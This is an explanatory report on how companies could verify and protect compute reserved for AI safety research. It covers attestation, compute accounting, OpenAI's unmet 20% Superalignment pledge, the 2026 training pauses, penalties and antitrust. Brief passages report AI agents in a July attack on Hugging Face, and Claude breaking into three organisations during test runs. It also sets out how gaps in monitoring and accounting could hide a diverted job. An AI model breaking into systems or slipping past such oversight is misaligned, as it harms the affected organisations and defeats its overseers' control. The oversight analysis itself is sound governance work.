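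Attestation gives an auditor a signed statement from the hardware about which software it ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When a protected job starts, the processor hashes the software about to run and signs the hash with its key. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with those of approved software.

Confidential computing adds encryption, so that even the machine's administrators can't read the weights or data while a program uses them. A pool could combine the two by having a key server give a machine the decryption key for the company's model only after the machine proves it is running an approved program. If reviewers had approved only software that reads the model's internal activity, the diverted job would not have received the key.

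Approving research code by its hash is awkward, because any edit changes the hash and a researcher may edit a program thirty times in an afternoon. The agents in the August study needed approval for every version of their code, but AI monitors gave the approvals and waiting did not inconvenience the agents. The pool could instead approve only the basic software and let people run their own scripts on top of it, but the signed statement would then leave out the scripts, which an auditor most wants to see.

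Companies can already buy confidential-computing hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that Nvidia's confidential mode did not yet support jobs that used several GPUs, which ruled out most large training runs. Nvidia has since announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor in this market, lists systems from the earlier Blackwell generation that protect up to eight GPUs working together.

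Buyers still have to trust the manufacturer. The security firm CENSUS tested attestation tools from Intel and Nvidia and found that the basic process worked, but that outsiders could not verify the firmware, the built-in software on which everything else depends. Official advice is also unfinished. NIST, the American standards agency, released a draft report on confidential computing in the cloud, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), for public comment in May.

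Petrie and colleagues propose a stronger mechanism called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could monitor everything going in and out. The second processor could sign statements such as "this model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train" without revealing how the developer trained it. It could also enforce rules, for example by encrypting a model's weights so that only approved devices could load them. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

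In a safety pool, this would let an auditor confirm that a model had stayed on the pool's own chips. But no one has a finished product, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper protection, chip owners' privacy and deployment cost among the remaining problems. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the full mechanism would come mainly in new chips, so older ones would run for years with few or no guarantees.

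| Tool | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and scheduler records | Who booked which chips, and for how long | In routine use |
| Workload classification | Whether a job was training | Usable if users cooperate; less reliable against disguise |
| Attestation and confidential computing | Which approved software ran | On sale, but buyers must trust the manufacturer |
| Hashing of all traffic | Whether the company's later account matches what passed | Designed but not built |
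| Metering built into the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Needs research |
| Flexible guarantees | Whether a job obeyed set rules | Needs research |

Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), are more hopeful about flexible guarantees. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify rules about the computations in each other's data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

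All these forecasts assume an opponent with a government's resources. An auditor at a single company has an easier task, especially with access to the building. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An embedded auditor who can count the chips and plug in a power meter does not have to wait for a new generation of hardware.

### Accounting for every GPU-hour

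Compute accounting takes all the computation the hardware could have done and subtracts the jobs the company can prove it ran. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the operator keeps a register of jobs, the auditor checks it, and together they show that too few hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. One way to check the register is to rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match.

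Suppose a safety pool has 1,000 H100s. In 30 days they offer

1,000 × 24 × 30 = 720,000 GPU-hours.

The declared jobs explain 690,000 of them, which leaves 30,000, or about 4%. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the usual number format for training. If the missing hours ran at 40% of that speed, they amount to

30,000 × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP.

By the approximation given earlier, this is enough to train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The result depends on the assumed chip speed. At the slower H100 speed implied by an example in Heim and colleagues' report, the missing hours come to about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP.

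How much the gap matters depends on the rule. Under an agreement that forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, an inspector could accept the gap, because the missing hours could supply only about 4% of a forbidden run. A safety pool's manager has to detect much smaller jobs. The diverted job in the example took about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the missing hours could cover nine such jobs. To rule out even one, the company would have to account for all but about 3,200 GPU-hours, or 99.6% of the total.

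Some of the missing time probably has an innocent explanation, since chips break down, wait for other chips and sit idle between jobs. Power readings can help identify idle time because a working chip draws considerably more power than an idle one. If the readings showed that the chips were idle for 28,000 of the missing hours, the remaining 2,000 could supply less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little for the diverted job.

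The 690,000 declared hours also need checking. Someone may have booked more time than a job needed, or used the job for something other than its registered purpose. Compute accounting would catch an undeclared job, but it would miss a declared job used for another purpose, because those hours would already be counted as declared.

### When two identical jobs have different purposes

An auditor with every tool in the table above could still be unable to tell which of two jobs was safety research. Suppose two teams each train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 100 million tokens of worked mathematics, using the same program and settings. One team wants to know whether a model that reasons at greater length is harder to monitor, and the other wants to sell a better mathematics tutor. Each job takes about three hours on one H100, and the two records differ only in the names and the stated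 purpose.

The main argument against relying on technical controls is that hardware cannot measure a job's purpose, which depends on what people intend to do with the result. That claim about the hardware is correct. The tools can establish who ran a job, how much compute it used and sometimes which code it ran.

Supporters of detailed records can reply that the records don't have to show a job's purpose if someone can use them to check it later. Heim and colleagues compare this kind of oversight to selective tax audits. A tax inspector can use a restaurant bill to work out whom to ask about which evening, even though the bill doesn't prove that the dinner was for business. An auditor could similarly ask the two teams what they did after the training finished. The safety team should have a set of monitoring tests, while the other team will probably have copied its model to a server for customers.

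I find no better answer to the diversion problem than this one, but it works only if the company keeps the right evidence.

The code and data have to remain available until the auditor asks for them, and the log has to keep tracking the new weights after the job ends. Storage is affordable. If 1,000 jobs a month each saved a 140-gigabyte model, a year's output would take up about 1.7 million gigabytes, which is a lot for a university but ordinary for a frontier company.

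The pool could also ban the export of weights trained inside it. The tutor team would then gain little from posing as safety researchers, because it could not sell the model. It could still learn that the recipe works and repeat the training elsewhere at its own expense. The ban would also hinder safety teams, since a company that wanted to release a model a safety team had made more honest would need an exception or a second training run.

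Later checks are much less effective against spillover. An auditor can establish that a capabilities team read a safety report, and may find the same idea in the next model's training code. But the team could have found the idea elsewhere, and the company has already benefited by the time anyone checks.

### Separate or shared hardware

A pool can have its own machines or a share of a larger cluster. Separate machines are much easier to audit because every job on them should be safety research, the auditor can count the chips, and all the data passes through a few cables. Cankaya and colleagues' gateways need this isolation. On a shared cluster, the same chip may serve a safety project in the morning and a product team in the afternoon, so an auditor has to trust the job labels or examine both teams' jobs.

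A separate pool wastes chips when demand varies. Suppose safety researchers need 600 chips for the first half of the month and 1,400 for the second. A separate pool of 1,000 has 400 idle in the first half and is 400 short in the second, so the researchers use 800 on average. On a shared cluster, they could lend out the spare 400 in the first half and use 400 extra in return in the second, for an average of 1,000, but they would have to be confident of getting that capacity back.

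Confidential computing makes sharing harder in another way. CENSUS found that the feature for splitting one GPU among several users was unavailable in confidential mode, so an experiment that needed only a seventh of a chip would have to occupy a whole one.

Separate machines also need their own copies of the company's models, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. They do nothing about spillover, because researchers can still use what they learned in other work. A reasonable compromise would be to put projects that train or modify the newest models on separate machines and leave the rest on the shared cluster. The auditor could then concentrate on the jobs where diversion would be most valuable.

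### The privacy cost of full records

A complete set of records would be valuable to a rival because it would show every idea the company's researchers had tried, including the failures. Harack and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because what a country reveals to prove it is keeping an agreement may also make it less secure. O'Gara and colleagues raise a different concern, that governments could use monitoring hardware for surveillance.

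Hashes reduce the risk, because the auditor holds only fingerprints until there is a reason to open a file. Physical measurements contain no code or text, but they can still expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used signals of this kind to recover a model's design and even its weights. Faster measurements are likely to reveal more. The pool's operator could keep the classifier's verdict and delete the recording after a few days, but an auditor who doubted the verdict would then have nothing to check it against.

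The researchers lose some privacy as well. A log of who opened which report would help an auditor trace spillover, but managers could also use it to see which employees had been reading about the company's safety failures. The company could prevent this by having the auditor hold the key to that part of the log.

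## Whether organisations keep compute for safety when it is scarce

A company can shrink a safety-only pool even if good records show that every job in it was safety research. Managers review chip budgets every few months, and safety projects compete for chips with products that earn money. In the best-known case at a large AI company, people who knew the safety team's work say most of the promised chips never arrived.

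### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

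OpenAI's promise of 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" was vague. The phrase excluded any chips OpenAI bought after July 2023, and may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received. The schedule was also unclear. According to one person cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody explained whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

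By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

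The team published an experiment on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, a problem that Anthropic's research agents worked on in 2026. But one source said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

The sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. If the five are right, the allocation depended partly on Sutskever's standing in the company.

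In August 2024 Altman described the promise differently, writing on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The original announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as additional. The promise is much easier to keep if that existing work also counts towards the 20%.

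In 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team's actual share had been 1% to 2%. That matches the slowest schedule Kahn's source could imagine, so OpenAI could in theory have planned to deliver the rest in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team during the first year.

### Twenty units in a growing company

Even if OpenAI had delivered the chips on time, the allocation would soon have become a small part of its compute. If a company has 100 units of compute, reserves a fixed 20 for safety, and triples its total every year, the reserve falls from 20% of the total to about 2% in two years.

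| Time since the promise | Company's compute | 20 fixed units as a share | Units needed for a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| One year | 300 | 6.7% | 60 |
| Two years | 900 | 2.2% | 180 |
| Three years | 2,700 | 0.7% | 540 |

Tripling is realistic, since OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, according to a January 2026 statement by its finance chief, Sarah Friar. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. The share of computing operations would be even smaller, because newer chips perform more operations with the same power.

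Safety's share also depends on the schedule. The company has 4,000 units in total over the four years in the table. If it gives safety 20 units every year, safety gets 80 units, or 2% of the total. If it spreads a single allotment of 20 units over the four years, safety gets 0.5%. A company could do this and truthfully say it had kept its promise, while most of the public would have expected 800 units.

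A fixed allocation of twenty units will run at least as many experiments of a given size in the third year as in the first. But safety researchers also need to study the company's newest models, and those experiments take more compute as the models grow. A safety team with a fixed allocation would gradually have to work on models that the company no longer cares much about.

### The companies' case against a fixed share

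Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls allocating compute the hardest problem at the company. According to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), he treats it as a question of where to invest capital and leaves most decisions about research compute to the heads of research. Managers who think this way can reasonably object that a fixed share stops them from moving chips to whichever project needs them most. A team of 25 might also have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips, but the company's managers kept refusing the team's requests when it had far less than that, so idle chips were not the problem.

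In 2024, Altman and Brockman answered Leike's criticism by arguing for more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. Kahn reports that they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a similar view in *An Alien Mind*, writing that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback and monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, which became possible only when OpenAI built models that reason this way.

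If he is right, a separate pool could cut safety researchers off from useful work. But managers who agree with him can also find a safety benefit in almost any project they want to fund. Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doubts that speeding up is right for the field as a whole. A fixed share of compute would protect safety researchers from the effects of this pressure on the people who allocate chips.

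Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging its safety and research staff under a new vice president. OpenAI then disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The company described this as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. The safety staff may gain influence over new models, but outsiders will find it harder to compare safety budgets from year to year.

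### What companies set aside in 2026

OpenAI has said that it moved 5% to 10% of its compute to safety in 2026. That is a smaller percentage than it promised in 2023, but it could be much more compute. The same share of the company's 2025 total of about 1.9 gigawatts would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts, or two to five times the 0.04 gigawatts implied by the 2023 promise. How much this helps safety research depends on what OpenAI counts as safety.

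Monitoring could account for much of what a company counts as safety compute. In August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported a figure that readers could easily confuse with OpenAI's earlier 20% pledge. The monitors add about 20% to the compute for the inference they watch, and the overhead varies with the type of work. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI was not giving 20% of its chips to alignment. If a company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for monitored inference, the monitors need another 6. The monitors may prevent a serious accident, but they don't give safety researchers more compute for experiments.

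OpenAI also moved engineers to a security drive. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects for it. The 25% is a share of projects, so it can't be added to the compute figures.

Anthropic described its own shift by the number of staff moved and the length of a delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run the models, with more than 100 others following. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

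Amodei called the delay "very substantial in a race" whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new shareholders might have preferred to hear about faster growth, and said he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

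Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It built them to prevent theft and uses them for frontier training as well, so they aren't a safety-only pool.

### Where the 2026 pauses drew the line

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, and they chose very different boundaries.

| Pause | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, and the largest planned training run | Training of models meant only for research, and most testing |
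| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on weaker models, and use of the strongest ones without tools |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and some riskier reinforcement learning | Most other training and research |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of new frontier models | Smaller internal research and work on existing models |

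In August, OpenAI stopped "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. The pause was defined by the purpose of the training, but a model can be dangerous before anyone plans to release it. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that roughly 95% of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. If OpenAI never meant to deploy that model, a similar one could have kept training through the pause. The stronger research environments were probably better protection than the pause.

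In September OpenAI defined its pause by type of activity, so its managers no longer had to ask what a training run was for. This closed the gap for research models, but it also stopped safety researchers from testing the most capable models or training them to behave better. A safety-only pool would need an exemption from such a rule to do some of its most useful work. OpenAI says the pause seriously weakened its competitive position. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that the pause followed a series of security breaches, and that it was unclear after Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November whether the pause had ended.

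A rule that singles out the "most capable" models also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI now favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much better at research and still be permitted under the rule.

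Constantin reports that in August Anthropic saw no need for a general pause. It had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company responded by halting external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier reinforcement learning. This was a sensible way to prevent another break-in, but the evaluations were themselves safety work, so halting them also disrupted efforts to find out what the models could do.

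The November delay targets the largest training runs. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei, in the notes to his essay, says smaller research continues and will make up for some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. MIRI's agreement cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress would cut the compute for a training run by about 12%. A run that would have taken 90 days would finish 11 days sooner, recovering roughly a quarter of the delay. Anthropic may be improving faster than that, in which case it would recover more.

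A pause also frees chips. Unless the company reserves them for safety, managers can use them to serve customers or run any research the pause still permits.

### A pool of 20 units that adds 8

Suppose a company with 100 units of compute already spends 12 on safety research. It announces a safety-only pool of 20 units and moves the existing projects into it. These are its accounts for the two years:

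| Use of compute | Year before the pool | First year of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | 45 |
| Capabilities research | 40 | 32 |
| Safety research on the general cluster | 12 | 0 |
| Safety-only pool | 0 | 20 |
| Idle or under repair | 3 | 3 |

Safety research has gained 8 units, because the other 12 are used for displaced work. If the company also ran 6 units of new product monitoring in the pool, safety research would gain only 2.

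Even the gain of 8 units can become a loss if the company's total compute grows. If the total rises to 300 units the next year and the pool stays at 20, safety has 6.7% of the compute. Before the pool existed, safety had 12%, which would now be 36 units.

An auditor needs company-wide accounts to detect displacement. These should count operations as well as GPU-hours and list monitoring separately. When a team moves or changes its name, the company should recalculate earlier years on the same basis, since a reorganisation like OpenAI's could otherwise look like a change in safety spending.

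The accounts should also list the safety teams' chip requests that managers refused. The Superalignment team's refused requests are much better evidence of a shortage than its small budget, which could also have meant that the team had few experiments to run.

Companies will object that such accounts would show rivals how much they are spending on their next model. That is a good reason to give the full accounts to an embedded auditor and publish only the safety totals. But companies can disclose more than they used to. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity changed over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign, although outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from internal code.

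### Penalties and whistleblowers

OpenAI paid no fine for missing its 2023 target, and it is hard to see who could have imposed one. The company had publicly stated its plans in ambiguous terms.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A promise of safety compute in a blog post would probably fall outside this duty unless the company also put it in the published framework. Companies have some freedom over what the framework includes. Mowshowitz complains on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

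A fine of $1 million is also small compared with the value of the compute. At the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy 500,000 hours, less than 6% of what a pool of 1,000 H100s supplies in a year. To deter a company that expected to be caught only one time in four, the fine would have to be more than four times the company's gain. If the company earned $5 million by diverting the pool's hours, the fine would have to exceed $20 million.

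A regulator could instead make the company provide the missing compute later, but the amount would have to grow with the company. Suppose a company with 100 units falls 10 units short, and has 300 units the next year. If it only has to provide the missing 10 units, it gives up 3.3% of its compute instead of 10%, so it gains by waiting. If it had to provide the same share, it would give up 30 units.

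Investors may enforce some promises too. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and American law forbids companies from misleading investors about important facts. Investors could sue over a false figure for last year's safety compute, but probably not over a vague plan for the next four years.

Each of these penalties depends on somebody finding out. The public learned about the refused requests at OpenAI because employees talked to a reporter. Kahn reports that his sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company for talking to him. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements with a clause that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company or acknowledged the clause. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company would change its exit papers.

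SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. A product team's use of the safety pool's chips may be neither, so an employee who reports it may not be protected. A law that created a safety compute floor should therefore protect employees who report missing compute, even if no one can show that the shortage was dangerous. Employees could go to the auditor first, so that they could share budgets and job records without making the company's secrets public.

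### Joint promises and antitrust law

In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. But InfoCom reports that the company also complains that it paused without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that it wants shared standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. This is the companies' best argument, because if a company with 100 units of compute reserves 25 for safety and an equally large rival reserves none, the rival has a third more compute for everything else.

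American competition law makes it risky for organisations to all promise the same share of their compute to safety. Holland & Knight explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effects, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. A good safety reason is unlikely to make such an agreement legal. If the agreement is part of a legitimate collaboration, a court weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

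The wording and structure of a joint promise therefore matter a lot. The firm contrasts an agreement to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, and giving chips to a shared pool run by a nonprofit would be close to it. An agreement that each company would reserve 25% of its own compute for safety would be harder to classify, because it would support safety research but also leave each company less compute for its products.

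The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Companies would also have to be careful about checking on each other, because competitors that exchange detailed compute plans could use them to coordinate in other ways. They could instead send their accounts to an independent auditor, who would tell the others only whether each company had kept its promise.

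Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. A legal minimum would avoid most of this problem, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. He also wants legislation because, as thezvi quotes him, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

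However, neither company has yet asked for a floor on safety compute. Mathur lists five principles from Amodei's essay: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of development. Altman and Brockman's statement, published a few hours later, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities but no way to enforce them.
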